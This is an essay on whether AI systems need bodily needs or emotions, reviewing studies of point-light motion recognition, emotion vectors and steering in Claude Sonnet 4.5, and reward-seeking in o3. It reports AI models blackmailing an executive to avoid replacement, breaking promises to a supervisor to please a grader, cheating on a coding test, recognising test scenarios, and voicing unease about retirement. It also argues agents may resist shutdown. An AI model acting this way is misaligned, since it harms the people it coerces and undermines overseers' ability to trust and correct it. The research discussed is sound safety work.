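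Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says in UCLA Health's article that an AI system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. Training can supply part of what he wants, since pretraining penalizes confident mistakes. But this penalty applies only during training, and Iacoboni and his colleagues want a signal that keeps working while people use the system. Such a signal for uncertainty could well be useful, for instance if it made an agent stop and ask before deleting files.

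A need for energy seems more dangerous. An agent that puts its own stability ahead of its task has a reason to resist being switched off, and the first proposed test would reward that priority. The team hopes that making systems vulnerable will make them more cooperative, but vulnerable animals fight over food as well as cooperate.

### A figure made of dots

Kadambi and colleagues illustrate what current models lack with a point-light display, a figure made of dots at the joints, which Vannuscorps and Caramazza also used. When the dots move, people immediately see someone walking or dancing. The team showed models a single still picture with the limbs spread out, which people can also recognise. Google's Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. Two other versions of Gemini did much better, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recognise the figure when the picture was turned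 by 20 degrees.

UCLA Health attributes people's success on this test to a lifetime of bodily experience, but the same article says that even newborns, who have never walked, recognise such figures as human. Newborns have moved in the womb and have internal states, so the body may still play some part, but a lifetime of experience can't be the explanation. Gemini's improvement between versions also counts against the idea that missing internal states caused the failure. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet given a multimodal language model internal embodiment in the biological sense.

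Many of the same researchers then tested six models on displays taken from moving people, using 158 clips of one person and 70 of two people interacting (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*). On clips of one person, the models averaged between 34% and 40%, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The human score was 93%, though only two people took the test. The models received only eight consecutive 128-by-128-pixel frames from each clip, which would be about a quarter of a second of movement at 30 frames a second. The researchers mention the small number of frames and the way the models combine different kinds of input as possible causes of the low scores.

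Recognising the dots does not seem to require internal states, since a network without them can do it. In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained a vision network on ordinary videos of ten actions, then tested it on figures made of six dots, which it had never seen. It got 69% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When they removed the part that learned typical patterns of movement, the score fell to 43%. An improved version did about as well as people.

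Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, found something similar with a harder kind of video, made of hundreds of random dots that kept only the movement of the original scene. People who had trained only on ordinary videos recognised 79% of the actions, down from 99% in ordinary video. A network with the same kind of training scored below people but well above the 20% expected from guessing, and it relied mainly on the part of it that processed motion.

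The failure of the multimodal models is therefore mostly evidence about perception. Experience of movement may also help with recognising actions, since Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that people born without typical arms recognised fewer arm actions from dots. But those people feel hunger and pain like anyone else, so a lack of bodily needs can't explain the result. Kadambi and colleagues could reply that internal embodiment includes a model of one's own limbs. That would be a reason to give AI a better model of how bodies move, but it wouldn't show that AI needs an equivalent of hunger.

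### Survival as one goal among others

Ma and Narayanan answer Damasio by treating survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal. Staying alive takes intelligence because the physical world is detailed, constantly changing and full of new situations. They argue that none of these features has to be physical, so a complex enough goal, or several goals together, in a complex enough digital environment could take the place of survival.

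The example of the hungry animal supports them, because a programmer could write the same rule for an agent in one line. "Energy" could be the money the agent has left to rent its server. Earning a little more would matter much more when the account was nearly empty than when it was full. The agent would have to plan ahead, weigh risks and change its priorities as its situation changed, as a bodily need is supposed to make an animal do.

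Nobody assigned survival to an animal, and the animal can't exchange it for another goal, whereas a developer can give an AI agent a new goal overnight. This makes the agent harder to predict. We can predict that any mammal will struggle for air, but to find out what a language model is likely to do, we have to look at its training and instructions. Having an assigned goal doesn't make the agent less intelligent, since a person who solves a problem for an employer uses as much intelligence as one who solves it out of curiosity.

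### Patterns learned from human writing

A language model has no biological reason to fear death or want food, but it might behave as if it did because it learned from the writing of people who have such motives. A model can better predict what a desperate character in a novel will do next if it represents the character's desperation. Developers then train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, and it may carry over some of what it learned about people into that role.

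Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion.
2. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. After removing some patterns that also appear in neutral text, they had a vector for each emotion.
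3. They checked when the vectors became active in other texts.
4. They added a vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and watched whether its behaviour changed. Researchers call this steering.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the dose, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

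Steering also changed what the model chose. The researchers had it choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and rated each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile".

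In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an assistant at a fictional company, and read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail when the researchers added or subtracted a small amount of a vector.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
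| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding "happy" or "sad" made the model less likely to blackmail. Adding a large amount of "angry" also reduced blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten anyone with.

Critics dispute how much these vectors have in common with emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaging fixed word vectors is also enough to tell which emotion a text is about, even when the text never names it. Finding emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions in any deep sense. The objection doesn't affect the steering results, which show that the vectors change what the model does.

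*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors affect output without reorganising attention, speed of decision and motivation as an emotion does in an animal. A frightened person, for example, looks for the exit, decides quickly and loses interest in food. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation and recover what was happening there. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete emotions. These are good reasons not to expect a model to stay angry for hours, but the changes in its behaviour are still real.

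The model probably doesn't reproduce all human motives equally. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that it also learned concepts of hunger and fatigue, but they say that assistants express such states rarely outside role play and express concern or frustration often. The nearest thing to fatigue in their examples came during a long programming session, when the "desperate" vector became more active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had work to do.

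### Motives that come from further training

Later training can change these patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, before and after its training as an assistant, how it felt about Anthropic one day retiring it. Before the training, it wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. Afterward, it wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector was more active.

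Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, may also create a motive that has little to do with emotion. A program called a grader usually decides which answers succeed. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

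In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For another, they described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

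| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, what the model had learned about the grader made far more difference. When the documents favoured honesty, the rate of broken promises fell from 24% at the early stage to 9% at the late one, so someone who tested the models only under that condition would have concluded that training had made them more honest.

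The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 kinds of test, the later copies increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. Training changed the model's choices much less when two of the other three disagreed, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

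The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker in some of them. The copies also had no safety training, so we can't infer from the figures how often the released o3 would break a promise. The model may have learned the idea of working for approval from what people write about exams and bosses. But its tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training strengthened the tendency.

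### Predicting behaviour from a body or from speech

An AI system without a body may still have goals and do more than it is told. Late copies of o3 often broke a promise when they had learned that the grader would reward breaking it. Someone might object that a real goal requires caring about the outcome, as a hungry animal cares about food. In that sense, we can say that o3 had no goals, but a system without goals can still break its promises.

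An AI system without a survival instinct may still try to preserve itself. An agent can't finish a job after someone switches it off, so it may have a reason to stay on even if it fears nothing. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might please its grader for a similar reason, to avoid modification that would interfere with another aim. The blackmail in Sofroniew and colleagues' test could come from this kind of reasoning or from human stories about people facing death. The steering results suggest that the stories play some role, but they don't rule out the reasoning.

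It would be hasty to infer humanlike motives from humanlike speech. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its successor's expressed unease about being retired is better evidence, because a related change appeared inside the model, but it doesn't show whether the model would act to avoid retirement.

Calm speech can be misleading too. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, the model had to add up 100,000 numbers faster than ordinary Python code could. It could cheat by checking only a few numbers and using a formula that worked for the test's regular lists. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time. When the researchers steered it slightly toward "desperate", it cheated every time, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. When they reduced "calm" instead, it cheated just as often and wrote in agitated capital letters.

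A better way to identify a motive is to change what the motive should respond to and see whether the behaviour changes, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader. If we suspect that a model blackmails people to avoid replacement, we can cancel the replacement and keep the rest of the story the same. If the blackmail continues, it must have another cause. But this only works if the model doesn't treat the story as a test. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone.
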